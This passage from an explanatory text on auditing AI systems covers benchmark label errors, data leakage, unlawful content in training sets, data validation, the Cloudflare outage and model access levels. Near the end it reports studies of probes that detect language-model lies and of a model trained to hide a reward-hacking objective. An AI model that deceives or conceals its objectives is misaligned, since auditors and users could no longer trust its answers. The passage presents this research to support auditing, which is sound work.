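| Agrees with the label on the 100 mislabelled records | 10 | 50 |
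| Measured accuracy | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| True accuracy | 93.6% | 87.8% |

The hospital would buy model B, although model A is almost six points better.

Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this pattern in ImageNet, but correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. The ranking changed drastically only on the mislabelled photographs alone, where a large model called NASNet fell from first place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of mislabelled photographs rose from 2.9% to about 9%. The word "destabilize" in their title refers to what could happen in noisier data.

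Annotation errors have distorted rankings in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52.8% of the items in one popular benchmark were faulty, as were 62.8% of those the researchers could check in another, counting ambiguous questions as faults. They corrected 100 random questions from the larger set behind the first benchmark and retested 16 AI agents on them. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score of 81% is about 8 points, so the exact new order is uncertain, but the old ranking was clearly unreliable.

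In Guo's audit of ImageNet-Hard, by contrast, correcting the answers changed the best model's accuracy by about one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. So a high error rate doesn't by itself show that a ranking is wrong. To find out whether it is, the auditor has to correct a sample and score the models again.

### Corrections to harder benchmarks

Difficult questions are harder to label, and several benchmarks for the strongest language models have needed large repairs. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba re-examined all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many academic subjects. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version. Experts made the final decisions, but they had seen answers from several AI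 models, which could have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to give.

In programming benchmarks, automatic tests take the place of labels, and a faulty test can reject a program that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models often failed, and these are more likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The review found about 82 flawed tasks, which means that at least 16% of the 500 are flawed.

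OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true number may be higher.

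Errors also spread between benchmarks because people build new test sets from old ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found wrong answers from older mathematics and knowledge tests in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants. Their method flags questions where stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer. Another AI model, rather than a person, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled.

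### Overlap between training and test data

If test items appear in the training data, a model's score partly measures memory. Suppose 20% of the test items were in the training data, and the model gets 98% of those right but only 80% of the rest. Its score will be 83.6%, which overstates how well it will do on new cases. Overlap in hospital data may be less obvious than a copied record. One patient may have one visit in the training data and another in the test data, so the auditor should match patients as well as records. *Auditing AI systems in practice* also warns against training on information from after the event that the model has to predict. A sepsis model that uses later antibiotic treatment as an input will do very well in testing but badly on the ward.

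An auditor who has both the training data and the test data can search for matches. Developers of large language models often keep their training data secret, in which case the auditor has to look for traces of the test data in the model. OpenAI had one AI model question three others about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, to see whether they could reproduce the solution. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. One gave the solution's exact code when given only a fragment of the description. This is strong evidence that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show how many.

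Mislabelled test items can help auditors detect a model that has been fitted too closely to a benchmark, because a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by good reasoning. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they can't tell which from the answers alone.

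Newer work frames the question as a formal statistical test. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests for single documents, for whole collections, and for finding the suspicious part of a collection. The false positive rate matters a great deal, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of documents that were not in the training data will produce about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 such documents.

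### Unlawful and private content

Sampling works badly for content that is rare but very serious. LAION-5B was an index of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that it included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They didn't view the material, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where possible. The observatory reported "hundreds" of known images, while DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023)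 reported more than 3,200 suspected images, over 1,000 of them confirmed.

LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it down in December 2023. In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the links with lists from child protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, according to 404 Media. That is about one in 2.6 million, so an auditor sampling images at random would need nearly 8 million for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The Decoder adds that many of the links were probably dead already, which makes 2,236 an upper limit for known material. But fingerprints can't identify images that nobody has reported, so there may have been others.

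Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers withdraw those models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) cited a report that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

Personal information is far more common. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned image links that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's résumés. CommonPool's makers had added a tool to blur faces. It detected about 90.5% of faces in their own comparison, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images. Users can also switch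 the blurring off.

The makers had already warned in their datasheet that sensitive data was "highly likely", so the audit mainly measured how much there was. Whether including this data is a breach depends on which law applies. Some privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information, but Hong and colleagues consider this exemption too generous for data scraped from the web. Someone who put a résumé online in 2015, for example, was probably looking for a job and not expecting the résumé to end up in a dataset.

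### Whether a defect affects the model

Even when these checks find a defect, they may not show whether it affects the model's behaviour. Fifty wrong labels among 40,000 may make no difference, but one unusual record may affect how the model scores the next similar patient. Data attribution means estimating which training examples influenced a particular output.

The simplest way to define a record's influence is to train the model twice:

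influence = score after training on all records − score after training without this record

If a model gives a patient a risk score of 0.62 when trained with a particular record and 0.57 when trained without it, the record's influence on that score is 0.05. Retraining the model without each of 40,000 records in turn would take about nine months at ten minutes per run. For a large language model, even one extra run may be too expensive. Researchers therefore use approximations such as influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how the model's weights, and so its score, would change if one record counted slightly less in training.

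An auditor should be cautious with the results. The obvious way to check an approximation is to retrain the model, which the approximation was meant to avoid. Training results also vary by chance, for instance with the order in which the model sees the records. If the patient's score ranges from 0.58 to 0.65 across five runs on identical data, a change of 0.05 after removing one record proves very little. Auditors can rarely be certain even about the easier question of whether a model trained on a given dataset at all. *idSCD* (2026) describes a method that looks for traces of a dataset inside the model, and warns users to treat its results as statistical evidence, not proof.

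Removing or changing a whole group of examples shows their effect on the model more clearly, if developers can afford to retrain it. CommonPool's makers trained models on images with and without blurred faces and found similar performance on their benchmarks. But the models trained on blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance, so the apparent effect of blurring depended on which behaviour they measured. Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect the influence of a single example. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which Stable Diffusion, given the caption of a training image, produced an almost identical image.

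The hospital's developers have an easier job because their model is small. They can convert the weights recorded in pounds to kilograms, retrain the model several times, and check whether the scores change more than they do between training runs on the same data.

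## Schemas and automatic checks on what enters the model

A live record has to reach the sepsis model within seconds, so software checks it automatically, usually against a schema. A small schema for the hospital might look like this:

| Field | Type | Unit | Allowed values | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Whole number | Years | 18 to 120 | Yes |
| Temperature | Decimal | °C | 30 to 43 | Yes |
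| Weight | Decimal | kg | 30 to 250 | Yes |
| Lactate | Decimal | mmol/L | 0 to 30 | No |
| Ward | Text | None | A, B, C or D | Yes |

Three records then arrive:

| Record | Age | Temperature | Weight | Lactate | Ward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 38.9 | 70 | 3.1 | B | Accepted |
| 2 | 64 | 102.0 | 82 | (blank) | A | Rejected |
| 3 | 58 | 38.4 | 154 | 2.2 | C | Accepted, but wrong |

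In record 2, a thermometer sent the temperature in Fahrenheit. No living patient has a temperature of 102 °C, so the software rejects the record. The blank lactate value is allowed because that field is optional. In record 3, the ward's scales sent pounds for a patient who weighs 70 kg. A range check can catch a wrong unit only if the wrong values fall outside the range of the right ones, which is true of temperatures but not of weights. Lowering the limit to 150 kg would catch record 3, but the software would also reject correct records for patients who weigh more than 150 kg.

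The unit column doesn't help either if the scales send only a number. It records the unit the hospital and the developers agreed on, and software can enforce that agreement only if the scales send "kg" or "lb" with the weight. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, call a value syntactically accurate if it is one of the permitted values, and semantically accurate if it matches the real world. If a shop lists a red shirt as "blue", the value is syntactically accurate but semantically wrong. A schema mostly tests syntactic accuracy.

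An auditor should also find out what happens to rejected records. The patient in record 2 has a fever and may have sepsis, but now has no risk score. If the doctor's screen shows "no score: check temperature", a nurse can correct the record. If it shows nothing, the check has prevented a wrong score, but staff get no warning about the patient.

The schema itself can be at fault. Suppose the hospital opens ward E and nobody adds it to the list, so the software rejects every patient there. Davis and colleagues, in their review, would call this a failure of completeness. Schelter and colleagues use the same word for the share of values in a column that aren't missing. The accepted records could score 100% on that measure while an entire ward is absent, so the auditor has to compare the schema with the hospital itself as well as the data. If an update makes the records software send "Ward B"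 instead of "B", this is a compatibility failure, since each program still works on its own. The auditor can test for this by running a sample from the updated software through the model's schema before the update goes live.

### Where the rules come from

A schema for five fields is easy to write by hand, but some systems have thousands of fields. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that hundreds of teams at Google used to check petabytes of data a day. The system infers a first schema from existing data, and engineers then correct it. For each feature, or input variable of the model, the schema can specify the type, the permitted values, how many values an example may have, and the minimum share of examples that include the feature. Engineers can also mark a feature as experimental or in full use, because an error in an experimental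 feature is usually less urgent.

In Amazon's Deequ, which Schelter and colleagues built, developers write "unit tests" for data, similar to the small tests that programmers write for each part of a program. A developer sets a rule, such as that a column must have no missing values or no duplicates, and the software determines what to measure. It then reports each failed rule with the measured value, for example that only 83.3% of a column's entries were among the permitted ones.

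Deequ can also suggest rules. Schelter and colleagues tested this on data about 5,180 Twitter users, generating suggestions from a random 10% and checking them against the rest. Most of them held. But the sample contained only ten languages, so the suggested list left out rarer ones such as Turkish and Hungarian. A hospital's list of wards could omit ward E in the same way if the sample came from before the ward opened. The software also suggested, very wrongly, that no two users had posted the same number of messages. A second model, which used column names to estimate whether values were likely to be unique, rejected that suggestion but also rejected a correct one about screen names. The researchers therefore expect a person to approve each rule.

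Some rules can catch a plausible but wrong value by comparing it with other information. Deequ can train a small model to predict one column from others and raise an alarm when the predictions get worse. On 845,000 fashion products, such a model predicted the brand from the name and other text, and scored up to 99.5% on a measure that combines missed and false answers. The hospital could more simply compare each weight with the patient's previous one. If the previous weight was 70, this check would stop record 3, which lists 154. It would not work on a patient's first visit, when there is no earlier weight to compare.

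*Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a shorter paper on the same system, warns that default values can hide missing data from these checks. If a program fills in every missing weight with 75, the column will have no gaps and every value will be within the range, although some of the weights are made up.

### Comparing training data with live data

Every record can satisfy the schema even when the records as a whole differ from the training data. Engineers call a difference between training data and live data "training-serving skew". They call a change from one batch to the next "drift", although many people use "drift" for both. Google's schema can set separate limits for skew and drift.

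A simple measure for a feature with separate categories is the largest difference in any category's share:

d = max |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of training records with the value *v*, and *q*(*v*) is its share of live records. With invented figures for the hospital's wards:

| Ward | Training data | Live data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| B | 25% | 22% | 3 points |
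| C | 35% | 28% | 7 points |
| D | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The largest difference is 12 percentage points, so a limit of 10 would trigger an alarm. The alarm may only mean that Ward A has many influenza patients, but the developers should still check whether the model works well for them.

One of Google's teams found a fault by comparing its training data with its live data. The team's model helped to collect customer feedback in apps. One text feature was in lower case in the live data but in mixed case in the training data, because separate programs prepared the two. The model treated the same word in a different case as a different value. If a word with a capital letter made up 40% of the training values, its share of the live data would be zero, and d would be at least 0.4. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model measurably improved.

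The measure is much less sensitive to faults that affect few records. If scales send the wrong unit for 4% of the hospital's records, that fault can change the share of patients in any weight band by at most 4 points, well within a limit of 10. In the ward with the faulty scales, where 40% of records are wrong, the change could reach 40 points. Auditors should therefore check whether the software compares the data ward by ward or only for the whole hospital.

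### Missed faults and false alarms

Software can also track how a measurement changes over time. In an example by Schelter and colleagues, Deequ issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its earlier average, and reports an error if it is more than four. If the hospital usually receives 1,000 records a day with a standard deviation of 40, a day with 870 records triggers a warning and a day with 830 triggers an error.

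Even a limit of three standard deviations produces many false alarms when the hospital runs enough checks. If a measurement follows a normal distribution, it will exceed the limit by chance on 0.27% of days. With 20 such checks, the hospital would have a false alarm about every two and a half weeks, and with 20,000, about 54 a day.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers at Meta once received an alarm whenever the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30%. So many of the alarms were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Meta already used schemas, which Shankar and colleagues consider "necessary but not sufficient". Testing each new model before release didn't solve the problem of corrupted data either, because Meta retrained its models every few hours or days and the test data came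 from the same corrupted batch as the training data. A new model could pass its test and then do badly once the bug was fixed.

Two numbers describe the trade-off. Recall is the share of real faults that trigger an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that point to a real fault. Suppose there are faults on 10 of 100 days:

| Limit for an alarm | Alarms | Real faults found | Precision | Recall |
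|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 9 | 30% | 90% |
| High | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |

Meta's engineers wanted a recall of at least 90%, so Shankar and colleagues compared methods by their precision at that level. Their own method, GATE, first groups features that tend to change together, such as whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds. It calculates six statistics for each feature every day, expresses them as standard deviations from the recent average, and averages them within each group. It then compares the day with the most similar earlier days, so an ordinary Saturday looks normal next to other weekends. A whole group of odd features triggers an alarm, but a single one rarely does. In one case, engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in performance. The most unusual group consisted largely of audio features, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

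GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on data from one Instagram system and 1.3 times on data from a second. Each system had at least 20,000 features, but each test covered only about 30 days. By the strictest definition of a failure, the first system had failures on 17% of days, or about five. A method would have to catch all five to reach 90% recall, so one difficult day could change the result considerably.

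Meta's definition of a fault also wouldn't suit a hospital. Shankar and colleagues counted a fault only on days when the system's performance dropped, because a model that recommends videos can still perform well when a feature it hardly uses is broken. In a hospital, one wrongly recorded body weight may change a patient's treatment without affecting any daily average. The hospital therefore also needs checks on individual records, and should probably accept more false alarms from them.

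### Checking the code that prepares the data

Schemas and drift checks examine the data that reach them, but they can't examine records that an earlier program has thrown away. The shortage of patients over 80 in the hospital's training data, for example, might come from a single line of code:

| Step in the preparation code | Records left | Patients over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Load the old records | 60,000 | 18,000 (30%) |
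| Add laboratory results | 58,000 | 17,400 (30%) |
| Remove records without a weight | 40,000 | 2,400 (6%) |

Nurses seldom weighed patients who couldn't stand, and most of those patients were over 80. The remaining 40,000 records all satisfy the schema.

*Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter) presents mlinspect, a tool that can produce this kind of table. It follows the records through each operation in the code and measures how the operation changes each group's share of the data. Because it tracks where each row came from, it can count patients over 80 even after the code has removed the age column. Developers don't have to change their code by hand if they use the common data science libraries it supports.

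A large change in a group's share can be correct. If the model is only for adults, for example, the code should remove all the children. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) accordingly write in *mlinspect* that software can help locate such problems but can't fully automate the detection of bias. Grafberger (2024) proposes tools in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* that would also rewrite the code automatically. The hospital's developers could use such a tool to compare the current model with one trained on data where the code keeps records that lack a patient's weight and estimates the missing value.

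### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a fault in the input to a machine learning model at Cloudflare, a company that passes traffic between websites and their visitors, disrupted a large part of the internet. The outage affected X, OpenAI and Anthropic, among many others, according to the network monitoring service ThousandEyes (2025). Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the causes the same day.

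Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file that lists its features. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines. The query looked up the columns of a table by the table's name but didn't specify the database. This had never caused a problem, because the account that ran the query could see the columns in only one database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to change the permissions so that accounts could also see the underlying tables in a second database. The query then returned many columns more than once, which added many duplicate features to the file.

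To save time, the software that read the file set aside memory in advance for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that the model used. The new file had more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size but doesn't explain how it went from about 60 features to over 200. The code treated a file above the limit as an error but didn't handle that error, so the program crashed and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' websites saw error pages.

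Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of this software at the time. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots blocked many real visitors, with no error message to explain why. The new version's crash did more damage, but the wrong scores could have been harder to notice if they had occurred alone.

The engineers first suspected an attack. The database change was reaching different machines gradually, so some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down. At 14:24 the engineers stopped production of new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an older one and most traffic was flowing again. All systems were back to normal at 17:06.

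The limit of 200 features checked the input, but it did so too late and led to a crash. Cloudflare lacked a check on the file before the software used it. Each row probably looked fine alone, so a schema that tested only individual rows could have missed the fault. Rules for the whole file, against duplicate feature names and against more than 200 features, would have caught it. The software also needed a safe response to a bad file, such as continuing to use the previous one. Cloudflare's first remedy was to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Engineers can easily neglect this because a file from a colleague's program seems more trustworthy than one from a stranger. An auditor can test for the same weakness by submitting a faulty file to a copy of the system and observing the result.

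### When the format is valid and the content is not

Software that uses a language model often makes each step return its answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, which consists of named fields and their values. A program called a parser reads the answer and rejects it if a field is missing or malformed, so the next step can use the answer automatically. An answer in a valid format may still contain wrong information.

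*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested how the two are related. The experiment used 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance regulator, each in four versions: one with clean evidence, one with a summary that left out details, one with some evidence missing, and one with conflicting information. In three stages, the language model GLM-5.2 made a decision on each version, audited the evidence and the decision for problems, and then handled the case as an escalation, in which it could try to recover from any problem. Of the 720 planned calls to the model (60 × 4 × 3), 713 left a usable record.

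| Evidence | Valid format: decision | Valid format: audit | Valid format: escalation | Success at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 51%, 52%, 42% |
| Summarised | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Partly missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0% |

A larger share of answers had a valid format when the evidence got worse, although the increases for partly missing evidence were small enough to be due to chance. Success fell to zero in every case. Someone who monitored only format validity would have concluded that the system was improving.

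All 141 valid audit answers about degraded evidence reported the degradation, though 6 were also marked for false assurance. But none of the 112 valid escalation answers recovered from it. Rahman points out that a component may detect a problem without having the information or authority to solve it. The experiment didn't test whether another search for evidence or a human reviewer would have helped.

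These results come from a single run of one model, and the measure of success is weak. An answer counted as successful if it had a valid format and the model marked it as valid in a separate field. No person checked the answers. With clean evidence, every answer in a valid format counted as a success, and with degraded evidence none did. The measure may show little more than whether the model detected poor evidence. A model that correctly declined to rely on bad evidence could have been counted as failing.

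The rise in valid formats is also hard to interpret, because only about half of the answers were valid even with clean evidence. Shorter evidence may have been easier to put into the required format. With newer methods that can force a model to keep to a format, the share of valid answers might start near 100% and have little room to rise. The experiment shows that a valid format is a poor sign of sound content, but not that worse evidence generally improves the format.

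Developers can sometimes turn a requirement about content into one that software can check. For example, they could require the hospital's chat assistant to include the identification number of the dosing guideline it used. A program could then look up that number and reject the answer if the hospital has withdrawn the guideline. The program should get the guideline's status from the hospital's database, because if the model fills in the status itself, it can write "current" for a withdrawn guideline and the answer will pass the format check.

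## Auditing the model

A model can be faulty even if its training data and live inputs are sound. For example, the hospital's developers might have stopped training too early or chosen a type of model that is too simple for sepsis. An auditor finds such faults by testing the model itself, and what the auditor can learn from the tests depends on how much of the model the developers let them see.

### Levels of access

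A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones and passes them on, and the last layer produces the output. Engineers call the layers in between "hidden". Access to a model comes in roughly four levels:

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | The label "high", or the text of a chat assistant's answer | How often the model is wrong, and whether it treats groups differently |
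| Probabilities | The score behind the label, or the probability of each word in an answer | How close a decision was, and how far a small change in the input moves it |
| Internal activity | The numbers in the hidden layers while the model processes an input | Whether the model contains information that its reply leaves out |
| Weights and training records | The model itself, and the data, code and logs from its training | Which model produced the replies, and how it may have acquired a behaviour |

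Researchers call access to only a model's replies "black-box", and access to its internal activity or weights "white-box". In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to also inspecting every part of it. They think black-box access is often enough. They also argue that no other material can replace the trained model, because the same training data can produce both a hiring model that discriminates and one that doesn't. Records of the training procedure are more useful for explaining a fault the auditor has already found, since they show what the developers trained the model to optimise.

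Companies resist deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets. Even black-box access carries some risk for them. Cen and colleagues suggest capping the number of queries because an auditor with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model.

### Testing behaviour

The simplest test is to give the model many cases and count the results. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the sepsis model labels women "high" more often than men. With 50 records from each group, the model labels 30% of the women and 20% of the men "high". The margin of error on the difference is

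1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.17

The measured gap is 10 percentage points, give or take 17, so the auditor can conclude almost nothing from it. With 5,000 records from each group, the margin of error shrinks to 1.7 points. Even then, the gap may be justified if more of the women had sepsis. The auditor should therefore also compare how often the model is wrong for each group.

In a stress test, the auditor alters the inputs and checks whether the output responds as it should. Here are some invented results from 1,000 old records:

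| Change to every record | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Round the temperature to one decimal place | Almost no labels change | 1 label changed |
| Replace the ward with a different one | Almost no labels change | 37 labels changed |
| Raise lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, by 2 mmol/L | No score falls | 3 scores fell |
| Give the weight in pounds | Some labels change | 64 labels changed |

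Moving a patient's record to another ward doesn't make the patient healthier, so the 37 changed labels suggest the model has learned something about the wards, perhaps that ward C takes the sickest patients. The last row measures how much damage faulty scales could do, which the hospital can learn before any scales fail.

An auditor needs only black-box access for most of this. But stress tests find only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test for, and the altered records may describe patients who could not exist, so a strange score for a 30 kg patient with the lactate level of a dying person isn't necessarily a fault.

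### Finding the features behind a prediction

A classifier can give the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose doctors usually place a ruler beside a mole when they suspect cancer. A model trained on their photographs may learn to recognise the ruler, and it will do well in testing if the test photographs come from the same doctors.

*Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* describes several kinds of methods for finding which parts of an image a skin cancer classifier relies on. Perturbation methods such as LIME alter parts of the image and measure how the classifier's score changes, so the auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals. Gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients calculate how the score responds to small changes in each pixel, which normally requires the model's weights. A doctor can then check whether the highlighted areas match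 the signs dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma.

These methods can mislead. Suppose the sepsis score rises from 0.20 to 0.80 as a patient's temperature goes from 37 °C to 39 °C, and then stays level. At 40 °C, a slightly higher temperature doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. This suggests that temperature is irrelevant, even though the fever caused the high score. Integrated Gradients can avoid this problem by adding up the changes along a path from a reference value to the actual one. It attributes 0.60 of the score to temperature if the reference is 37 °C, but none of it if the reference is 39 °C. The auditor therefore has to report the reference value along with the result.

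A highlighted mole also doesn't show whether the classifier responded to its colour or its shape. Counterfactual images can help. These are realistic versions of an image, changed just enough to reverse the classifier's decision. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a way to generate them for photographs of the retina. The algorithm turns a healthy eye into a diseased one by adding signs of disease while keeping the patient's pattern of blood vessels. If an auditor used the same approach on moles and a ruler appeared in the image that reversed the decision, the fault would be obvious. However, a generated image may change several features at once, so the auditor should confirm the cause by altering each one separately.

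### Reading internal activity with a probe

Pixels and temperatures mean something to a person, but the numbers in a hidden layer usually don't. Auditors can use a probe, which is a small model trained to read one property from another model's activity. To build a lie detector, for example, an auditor runs a language model on questions where it is known whether each reply is a lie, records the activity *a* in one layer, and fits a formula such as

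chance of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The auditor then tests the probe on statements that weren't in the training set. A good result shows that the layer contains information related to lying, but not that the model uses this information or that the probe will recognise a different sort of lie.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

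Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used probes to measure how an auditor's resources affect the result. They varied the level of access, the amount of data and the size of the probe, their measure of computing power. They trained probes 64 times for each combination, then looked for combinations that performed equally well. Such matches would show, for example, whether an auditor with little access can make up for it with more data.

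This is an experiment for researchers, who need full access and the correct answers to run it. A real auditor would use the results to decide what to ask for.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** The first task was to estimate the difference between two groups in a classifier's average prediction. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, some of which they rewarded for a large gap and others for a small one. A probe saw between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses and estimated the gap. Its average error fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

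| Extra resource | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| More queries, with a probe of at least 10,000 parameters | 4 to 10 |
| A larger probe | 2 to 10 |
| More access to the classifier | 1 to 3 |

Access to the model's internals matters little here because a fairness gap is defined by its outputs, which the auditor can already see. The probes were trained on 1,155 similar classifiers with known gaps, an advantage few auditors will have.

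**Detecting misreported responses.** In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query but sends back the model's response to a different input. A hospital's supplier might do this to hide a poor result from an auditor. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

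Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however much data they had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains more information about which input the model really received. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

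These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. The simulated developer chose a substitute response with a similar confidence level. When the researchers left out that precaution, the raw score alone was enough to detect the substitution nearly perfectly. A more determined developer could also invent the internal activity. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder to do convincingly but would also require a better probe to detect.

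**Detecting lies.** The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged simple statements, sometimes with an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed that instruction and gave a wrong answer to a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. In one such reply, Llama described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a type of cuisine. The probes saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction. With the largest probe, the average AUROC was:

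| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit of internal access came from a single layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and a simple formula like the one above did about as well as the best probes almost everywhere. The experiment varied only the size of the probe, so it doesn't show that auditors of language models need little computing power. They may need far more to run long test conversations or to retrain a model.

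The table also shows what one resource is worth in terms of another. An auditor with only the text needs 3,000 transcripts to reach 0.86. With the word probabilities, fewer than 1,000 would do. Replacing a hidden layer with data is harder, and how well it works depends on the model:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 |
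| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A regulator who studied only Mistral might conclude that auditors don't need internal access, although the results for Qwen suggest that they do.

The probes' most serious limit was their poor performance on other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user who says they are planning an attack. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on these lies, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, where the model chose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Adding more transcripts of the original kind often made performance on other lies worse. The probes may have learned to detect the effects of an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason.

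A high AUROC can also overstate how useful a detector is, because roughly half the replies in the experiment were lies. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it will flag 90 of them along with 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false.

Goyal and colleagues don't claim that their curves apply to other audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data, none of the levels of access included weights or training data, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

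### Searching for a hidden objective

In these tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested the harder case in which the auditor doesn't. They gave a language model an objective related to reward hacking (earning a high score in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) and trained it to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

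Three of the four teams found the model's objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to the API did not. People often use this result to argue for deeper access, but four teams is a small sample, and the result doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. Searching the training data alone might have been enough.

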